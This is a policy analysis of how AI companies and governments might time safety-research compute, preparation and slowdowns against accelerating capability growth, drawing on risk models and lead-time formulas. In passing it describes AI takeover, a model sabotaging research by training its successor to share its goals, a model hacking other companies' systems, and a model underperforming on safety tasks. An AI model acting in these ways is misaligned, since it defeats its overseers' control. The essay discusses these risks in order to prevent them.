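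Discrete thresholds have a practical advantage over a smooth curve because they give people a definite moment to demand action. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to build better filters for dangerous content, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. A company that falls a little behind a gradual schedule every month may never face such a moment. Publishing the safety share every few weeks would help because outsiders could compare it with the schedule.

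### Is growth speeding up?

If capability once doubled every seven months and now doubles every four, a company can put four months into the formula and place its trigger correctly. The trigger is late only if growth speeds up again after the company has set it.

METR's data suggest that capability growth sped up at least once, around 2024. It is less clear whether growth is still speeding up. AISI's shrinking doubling time for cyber tasks suggests that it is, and so does METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, though outsiders can't check most of the evidence for that estimate. In the first example, growth reaches twice its original pace after three doublings.

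Other evidence suggests steadier growth. In Anthropic's examples, the doubling time grew longer from one year to the next, although three models are too few to establish a trend. Naam sees slower progress on real tasks than METR's chart implies. AI's rising share of research work doesn't settle the question, because research also depends on compute and on waiting for experiments. Gan assumes that quadrupling the compute for capability research only doubles its speed.

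A continuing speed-up is therefore plausible but unproven. Ruling it out would be a more dangerous mistake than allowing for one that doesn't happen, because a speed-up can cut the warning time by more than half. A moderate allowance assumes that each doubling takes 90 percent as long as the last. This lowers the trigger for six months of warning from 35 to 19 percent of the danger level. If growth stayed steady instead, the warning would come about three and a half months too early.

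### Safety knowledge that accumulates

A company that relies on a trigger assumes that alignment results start to matter when AI reaches the danger point. In Gan's model, danger is present throughout the takeoff period, and safety research reduces it from the first month. In this model, even if the trigger fires in time, the company has faced more danger than necessary because it learned too slowly in the months before.

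In the model, safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S. The stock starts at zero and grows every month by

growth of S = σ × y(s)

where s is the share of compute in safety research, and σ is the amount of knowledge gained per month at a share of 5 percent. The multiplier y shows how much faster a larger share builds knowledge:

y(s) = ½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)

At the 5 percent share, half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, because a company also learns by studying the models it already uses. The other half has diminishing returns, so quadrupling the share to 20 percent only doubles that half and makes learning 1.5 times as fast overall.

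Knowledge then reduces the hazard, which is the monthly risk of losing control, given that it hasn't happened yet:

hazard = (state risk + step risk × pace of capability) × e^(−S)

State risk comes from using a model of a given capability, and it accumulates each month. Step risk comes from training a stronger model, and it depends on how much capability rises. Knowledge, S, reduces both in the same proportion, and each gain of 0.69 in S halves every later hazard. If H is the total hazard over the takeoff period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

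Gan fits the model to the AI Futures Project's example, in which the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent. Gan sets σ to 0.0861 per month so that a 12-month pause in capability research at the start of the period would lower that probability to 40 percent. Capability research gets half of the compute, safety 5 percent and customers 45 percent. Gan then lets a regulator take some of the customers' compute for safety, up to a loss of 11.5 percent of the value that customers get from AI services during the period. Taking compute at a constant rate up to this limit raises the safety share to 14.77 percent and lowers the probability of catastrophe to 57.7 percent, while capability research keeps its half.

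### What six months of delay costs

At a safety share of 14.77 percent, y is 1.359, so the company learns 35.9 percent faster than at 5 percent. If it raises the share six months late, it lacks

0.0861 × 0.359 × 6 = 0.186

units of knowledge that it would otherwise have had. It never makes up this shortfall, so every hazard after the sixth month is e^0.186 = 1.20 times as high, or about 20 percent higher. The table repeats the calculation for other delays and adds up the hazard over all 18 months.

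| Safety share raised | Hazard after the increase, compared with no delay | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | | 57.7% |
| 3 months late | 10% higher | 61.0% |
| 6 months late | 20% higher | 64.4% |
| 12 months late | 45% higher | 70.6% |
| Never | | 75.0% |

A six-month delay loses almost two fifths of the benefit. These figures are calculated from an assumed calibration, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk from AI. The comparison also slightly favors the early increase, because a company that waits takes less from its customers.

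Even when the burden on customers is held equal, early safety spending does better in the model. Gan tested rules that change the safety share once. Among those that take compute only from customers, the best gives safety 25.8 percent until AI is 30 percent of the way up the capability scale, then returns to 5 percent. Reaching that point takes about 12 months. This rule reduces the probability of catastrophe to 52.1 percent. A trigger instead starts with a low safety share and raises it later.

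Gan's rule can cut safety research just as the most dangerous models arrive, which few people would want. It can do so because the model assumes that old knowledge applies to new models with no loss of value, and that danger ends with the takeoff period. The model also assumes that learning depends on the share of compute and not on the amount, so using ten percent of a small stock of chips in the first month produces as much learning as using ten percent of a stock eight times as large in the last. Early safety research is therefore so worthwhile in the model largely because of these assumptions.

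### When waiting would be better

Later research might be much more productive because better AI would be doing it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, agrees that this is possible and adds that newer knowledge has less time to become outdated. But waiting does nothing to reduce the earlier hazards, and if a regulator has set a maximum monthly risk, a late pause can't undo an earlier breach. Learning is also slow. In the fitted model, even with all compute in safety research, it takes 2.9 months to halve the hazard once and at least 17 months to bring the final model's hazard below a ceiling of about 1 percent a month.

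The first of Gan's papers works out when the advantage of starting early would disappear. Under its assumptions, safety's compute should shrink relative to that of customers over time, unless

growth rate of σ > λ / A + G / 2 − r + (μ / 2) × pace of capability

Here λ is the current hazard, A is the hazard still to come, G is the growth rate of compute, and r is the discount rate. As A shrinks, new knowledge has less left to protect. The last term reflects rising model quality, measured by μ, which increases the loss from each chip taken from customers.

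Quality rises tenfold over the period, but customers' valuation rises only with its square root, or about 3.2-fold. If the productivity of safety research grows steadily with capability, it has to rise by more than that for waiting to be worthwhile, though such a rise is not sufficient. With the other terms at their values on the model's full-speed path, productivity would have to rise roughly fifteenfold or more.

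This apparently strong case against waiting depends heavily on assuming that a larger stock of chips doesn't help safety research, which accounts for most of the gap between 3.2 and 15. If the part of learning that uses compute instead grew with the square root of the stock, a rise of about 3.4-fold would be enough at the start of the period. Greenblatt's optimistic scenario implies a rise of about threefold for safety research. Starting early therefore comes out ahead in the model, but a different view of future AI workers could reverse that result.

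The condition also is only about how compute is split between safety and customers. It doesn't show that safety's share of total compute must fall, because the share for capability research can change too.

### Extra time at low capability

The AI Futures Project raises a related objection to slowing AI by limiting capability research to a constant percentage of compute. Most of the extra time comes while AI is still relatively weak. The group would rather have that time late in the takeoff, when moving too fast is more dangerous and smarter AI can do more alignment work per month.

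In Gan's model, if a company cuts capability research from 50 to 25 percent of its compute, the takeoff period lasts 22.1 months instead of 18. About three of the four extra months come in the first quarter of the capability scale. The second half of the scale, which has three quarters of the hazard at full speed, gets about 11 extra days. Compute keeps growing during the delay, so the company reaches the later levels with more chips and passes through them almost as fast as before.

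The objection applies to a limit on capability research. A constant safety share that takes its compute from customers adds no time at any capability level, so it avoids the objection but also lacks the benefit of a slowdown. Extra time at low capability is still useful if the knowledge lasts. When Gan gives the regulator a larger budget, the best rules cut capability research mostly at the start, because an early delay gives safety research more time before every later level.

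The disagreement is about how much of what today's AI can learn will still be true of much stronger AI. If most of it carries over, early months are valuable, as in Gan's model. If little does, the AI Futures Project is right to want the time later. The experimental evidence so far is mixed. One of Wen's methods produced no clear gain on a production model, but Chen's team had more success when its AI worker trained the production model directly.

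The AI Futures Project prefers a limit on each company's monthly risk, enforced by independent assessors, because this slows companies most when the danger is greatest. It also suggests a simpler rule that lets companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. In its simulations, progress under this rule is faster at low capability and slower at high capability than under fixed compute shares. The rule also has a larger effect when takeoff is fast, which is when a fixed threshold gives the least warning.

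## What can be prepared so that less warning is needed?

A company can reduce the warning it needs by responding faster, or get more warning by slowing the growth of capability. In the lead-time formula, the trigger depends only on the ratio of the lead time to the doubling time, so halving the lead time has the same effect as doubling the doubling time. If capability doubles every four months and the company needs six months of lead time, either change raises the trigger from 35 to 59 percent of the danger level. A company can speed up its own response without anyone else's agreement, but slowing capability growth is harder because its rivals may not slow down too.

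### From six months to two and a half

The table compares the 22-week schedule with that of a company that has prepared as much as it can. The shorter times are also invented.

| Step | Unprepared | Prepared | What the company did beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the signal | 2 weeks | 1 week | Tested its models during training |
| Decide to act | 4 weeks | 1 week | Agreed who decides and what happens next |
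| Move compute | 5 weeks | 1 week | Chose which jobs would give up chips |
| Build tasks, while compute moves | 6 weeks | 1 week | Kept a task pipeline running |
| Do the research | 6 weeks | 4 weeks | Collected earlier results to start from |
| Validate the results | 4 weeks | 2 weeks | Tested its review methods |
| Response time | 22 weeks | 9 weeks | |
| Margin | 4 weeks | 2 weeks | |
| Lead time | 26 weeks | 11 weeks | |

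The lead time falls from six months to about two and a half, and the trigger rises from 35 to about 65 percent of the danger level. The company can then wait for stronger evidence and will have fewer false alarms. But it also has to measure a higher level of capability, which requires even longer test tasks. If the danger point is a time horizon of 160 hours, the trigger moves from 57 to 104 hours.

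Preparation helps more when growth is speeding up. In the earlier example where each doubling took 80 percent as long as the last, a trigger at a quarter of the danger level gave 2.9 months of warning. That is far too short for a 22-week response, but a nine-week response would finish almost four weeks early.

About half of the improvement comes from better organization. If the company speeds up only the first four steps, it responds in 13 weeks, and with a four-week margin its trigger is 51 percent. Raising the trigger to 65 percent also requires faster research and validation and a smaller margin, which are harder to achieve.

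The two-week margin is also thin. Suppose practice reduces the standard deviation of the response time from 1.5 months to half a month, while the danger's arrival remains uncertain by two months. For a 90 percent chance of being ready, the company then needs a lead time of 4.7 months and a trigger at 44 percent, much better than the 8.2 months and 24 percent it needed before. But more than half of the 4.7 months is margin, nearly all of it due to uncertainty about when the danger will arrive, which practice inside the company doesn't reduce.

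### Building before the alarm

*Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, a post on the Redwood Research blog, advises devoting most early safety resources to preparation. Some safety researchers think months of work beforehand are worthwhile even if they save only days later. They expect time to be extremely scarce between training the first AI that could cause a catastrophe and putting it to work inside the company that built it. They also expect that few people will be able to do the safety work and that each day of delay will matter a great deal.

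Ten engineers who each cost $250,000 a year would cost $1.25 million if they spent six months building tools for alignment experiments. If holding back a new model costs the company $10 million a day, tools that shorten the delay by one day would save eight times what they cost.

The most useful preparation is probably to keep a task pipeline running and test every new model on it. Staff would find many of the loopholes while they still had time to close them, and would learn what their AI workers do badly. In *AI #194*, thezvi mentions a finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. A company that planned to use Astra for alignment would want to know this months before the trigger fired.

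Work on today's models may not carry over to stronger ones. It could also do harm, because a misleading experiment can leave researchers confident in a wrong idea when they would otherwise have had no opinion. Supporters of early work acknowledge both risks, and they expect less from the exact numbers in today's experiments than from reusable tools, rough guidance on which methods to try first, and knowing who is good at which kind of work.

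Each time a company gets a new model, it can measure how much carries over by rerunning the methods that worked on the last one and recording how many still work and how long it took to adapt the pipeline. If adapting it takes a week every time, the table's figure of one week is credible. If staff have to rebuild most of the pipeline, the company should go back to allowing six weeks or more.

Preparation also takes up the time of scarce experts. If a company has 20 experts who can judge alignment research and five of them prepare for half a year, it loses two and a half person-years of their other work. Some of that preparation may soon take much less time. Suppose a tool takes seven months to build now but would take two with the better AI available in six months. A company that waits gets the tool one month later but can spend the first six months on other research. It therefore makes sense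 to leave routine programming to engineers or later AI, and to save the experts for defining scores and testing reviewers.

### Reviewers, decisions and rehearsals

Testing AI reviewers in advance could save more time than any other preparation. In the earlier example, experts spent eight weeks testing them after the research had ended. If the experts finish the tests beforehand, they can use the reviewers to check 200 results a week from the first day. AI workers produce 100 a week, so no backlog forms, and the last two weeks can go to the overall safety assessment. The experts would still have to repeat some tests for each new model, because a reviewer that was reliable on one model's research may miss the next model's mistakes.

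Management can also make most of its decision in advance by writing down which measurement counts as a warning, who orders the shift, which jobs lose their chips and how long the shift lasts. When the warning came, the person in charge would only have to confirm that the reading was real.

A rehearsal would show whether the plan works. For example, a company could move 2 percent of its compute to alignment for two weeks, twice a year, and record how long each step took. It might discover that the chips it had chosen were unsuitable for training experiments, or that nobody had time to review the results. It would also get its first data on how much the response time varies.

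Anthropic came close to a full-scale rehearsal in late 2026. It postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. The company said no safety incident had prompted the delay, so a large AI company can evidently do this without an emergency. But some of the effort went into fixing more than 18,000 security issues, so the number of people moved overstates the shift to alignment.

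Staged alerts suit a company that doesn't want to keep everything ready all the time. For example, it could update its pipeline and test its reviewers when capability reaches 35 percent of the danger level, then move the compute at 65 percent. If capability doubles every four months, the two alerts come about three and a half months apart. If growth speeds up, the company has less time to prepare, so some of the work should still begin before any alert.

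### A required share that starts small

A company could also do some of the alignment work continuously, without waiting for a warning. The AI Futures Project suggests that the US government require AI companies to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research, starting at about 5 percent and rising to perhaps 25 percent. Companies could also meet the requirement by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits.

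A regulator would struggle to enforce this by judging each project, because safety and capability research overlap and the company knows far more about its work than the regulator. The proposal would therefore require companies, by default, to publish the results and code of everything they run on the required compute. A company that used that compute for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with all its competitors.

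Companies won't use their newest production code in an experiment if they have to publish it, so they might study models too different from the ones that matter. The AI Futures Project would therefore allow exceptions, for example for code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors for permission to withhold more. The auditors would see the full records and make sure companies still published any progress in capability.

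The initial minimum of 5 percent is low enough that it would do little harm even if companies effectively spent all of it on capability research. The regulator could adjust the publication rules until the work improved safety without advancing capability much, and only then raise the minimum. Anthropic's safety work probably took about 4 percent of its total compute in July 2026, so at first the company would have to add little compute but publish much more.

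Some of the safety work would still make AI more capable. In one example, the AI Futures Project allocates 70 percent of compute to customers, 25 percent to safety and 5 percent to capability research. It assumes that the safety work advances capability as much as another 5 percent of compute would, which doubles the effective amount of capability research, though the true spillover could be larger or smaller.

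A gradual rise also avoids taking many chips away from other teams at once. Suppose a company's compute doubles every six months and it raises the safety share from 5 to 25 percent over a year. Total compute quadruples, so all other work still ends the year with about three times as many chips as it started with. If the company made the same change overnight, all other work would lose a fifth of its chips, and the company would suddenly have to find useful tasks for five times as much safety compute.

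The proposal depends on auditors who can see what a company is doing. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the companies have not fully kept this promise, partly to protect their intellectual property. If the auditors' access had similar gaps, a company could hide capability research among the permitted exceptions. The AI Futures Project wants to test a minimum of 5 to 20 percent now, while such faults do less damage.

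### Slowing the approach

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that companies also had to slow capability growth so that prevention had time to keep up.

Dean and Larsen propose capping the share of compute that goes to capability research. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. A simple calculation suggests that this is plausible. In their invented example, a company starts out using 66 percent of its compute for capability research. If its total compute doubles every six months, 15 percent of the total will equal that original amount after about 13 months. The calculation ignores the effect of better AI workers.

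By the same simple calculation, the cap delays capability research once, and the chips available for it then grow as fast as before. If the cap starts long before the trigger fires, companies get the extra year mostly for preparation. If companies impose the cap when the trigger fires, they can spend more of the year on research with stronger AI workers, but they have to make an enormous change in a hurry. Dean and Larsen think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that time to agree on more durable rules.

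The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule would instead keep each model out of AI research until nine months after its training. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a nine-month-old model has about 21 percent of the newest model's time horizon. If it doubles every two months, the older model has about 4 percent. The rule therefore slows companies more when AI is advancing faster.

The rule would also give alignment researchers a fixed minimum of time. Suppose a company's new model turns out to be capable of sabotaging AI research, for example by training the next model to share its goals. The company would have nine months before it could use that model to build a successor, more than the 8.2 months an unprepared company needs for a 90 percent chance of being ready. The rule would offer less protection against other dangers, such as a model that breaks into other companies' systems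 while staff are testing it.

But alignment research would also lose the strongest AI workers unless the rule made an exception for it. The AI Futures Project would like such an exception, if auditors can stop companies from abusing it. One option is to allow AI safety research only on compute whose results the company must publish.

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, and said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time. Fourteen days would cover detection and the decision in the prepared schedule, but none of the research. Sixty days would fall three days short of the full nine-week response, and 90 days would cover it with almost four weeks to spare.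 None of these periods would be enough for a 22-week response, so a short waiting period is much more useful to a company that has prepared.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development altogether as infeasible and undesirable. But according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he wants legislation that blocks models above certain capability levels unless safety has improved enough. Like a company's own pause, such a rule would make up for a late response if somebody can measure the threshold and the next model doesn't far exceed it.

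### If rivals keep going

A company that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to its competitors without delaying the danger much. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* points out that in 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to allow looser requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

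OpenAI says its pause in September hurt its competitive position. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that the company proposes shared standards under which developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. This would keep cautious companies from losing ground to less cautious ones. But if companies agree to slow down, they may break American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds that existing exemptions give only partial protection, so companies may need the government's involvement or a new law.

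An American law would not bind Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts them six to seven months behind, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they could not learn from American work. When American companies slow down, Chinese companies have fewer new models and methods to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or on the use of AI in research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. The AI Futures Project thinks China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. Both estimates assume that Chinese companies would keep relying on American work, which may not last. Still, they suggest that the United States could slow down for several months without an agreement with China.

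### Thresholds that a government can act on

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) that the government work out which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff to safety research, to protecting society against new AI capabilities, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues hope that people who disagree about how fast AI will improve could still agree on what to do if it crossed a stated threshold.

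A shorter version, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, warns that this strategy will be impossible to implement without preparation now. Suppose the government needs six months after the signal to agree on thresholds and incentives, and companies then need their usual six-month lead time. Under the lead-time formula, with a four-month doubling time, waiting 12 months instead of six lowers the trigger from 35 to 12.5 percent of the danger level.

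Much of the plan would make the government better able to act. For example, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models, would get at least $84 million a year and a direct line to senior officials. It could place staff inside AI companies and pay for some of their alignment teams' compute. Fist and colleagues also support a bill that would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models used only internally. That deadline would not have helped OpenAI discover the Medicare incident sooner.

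Fist and colleagues are unsure whether slowing automated AI research would do more good than harm, so they chose measures that should cost little or be useful even if the danger never comes. Usefulness in either case is also the best argument for a company to prepare early, since tested reviewers and a working task pipeline improve its ordinary safety research. The plan does not yet set the thresholds, and Fist and colleagues leave open how much time policymakers would have to decide if capability kept growing exponentially.
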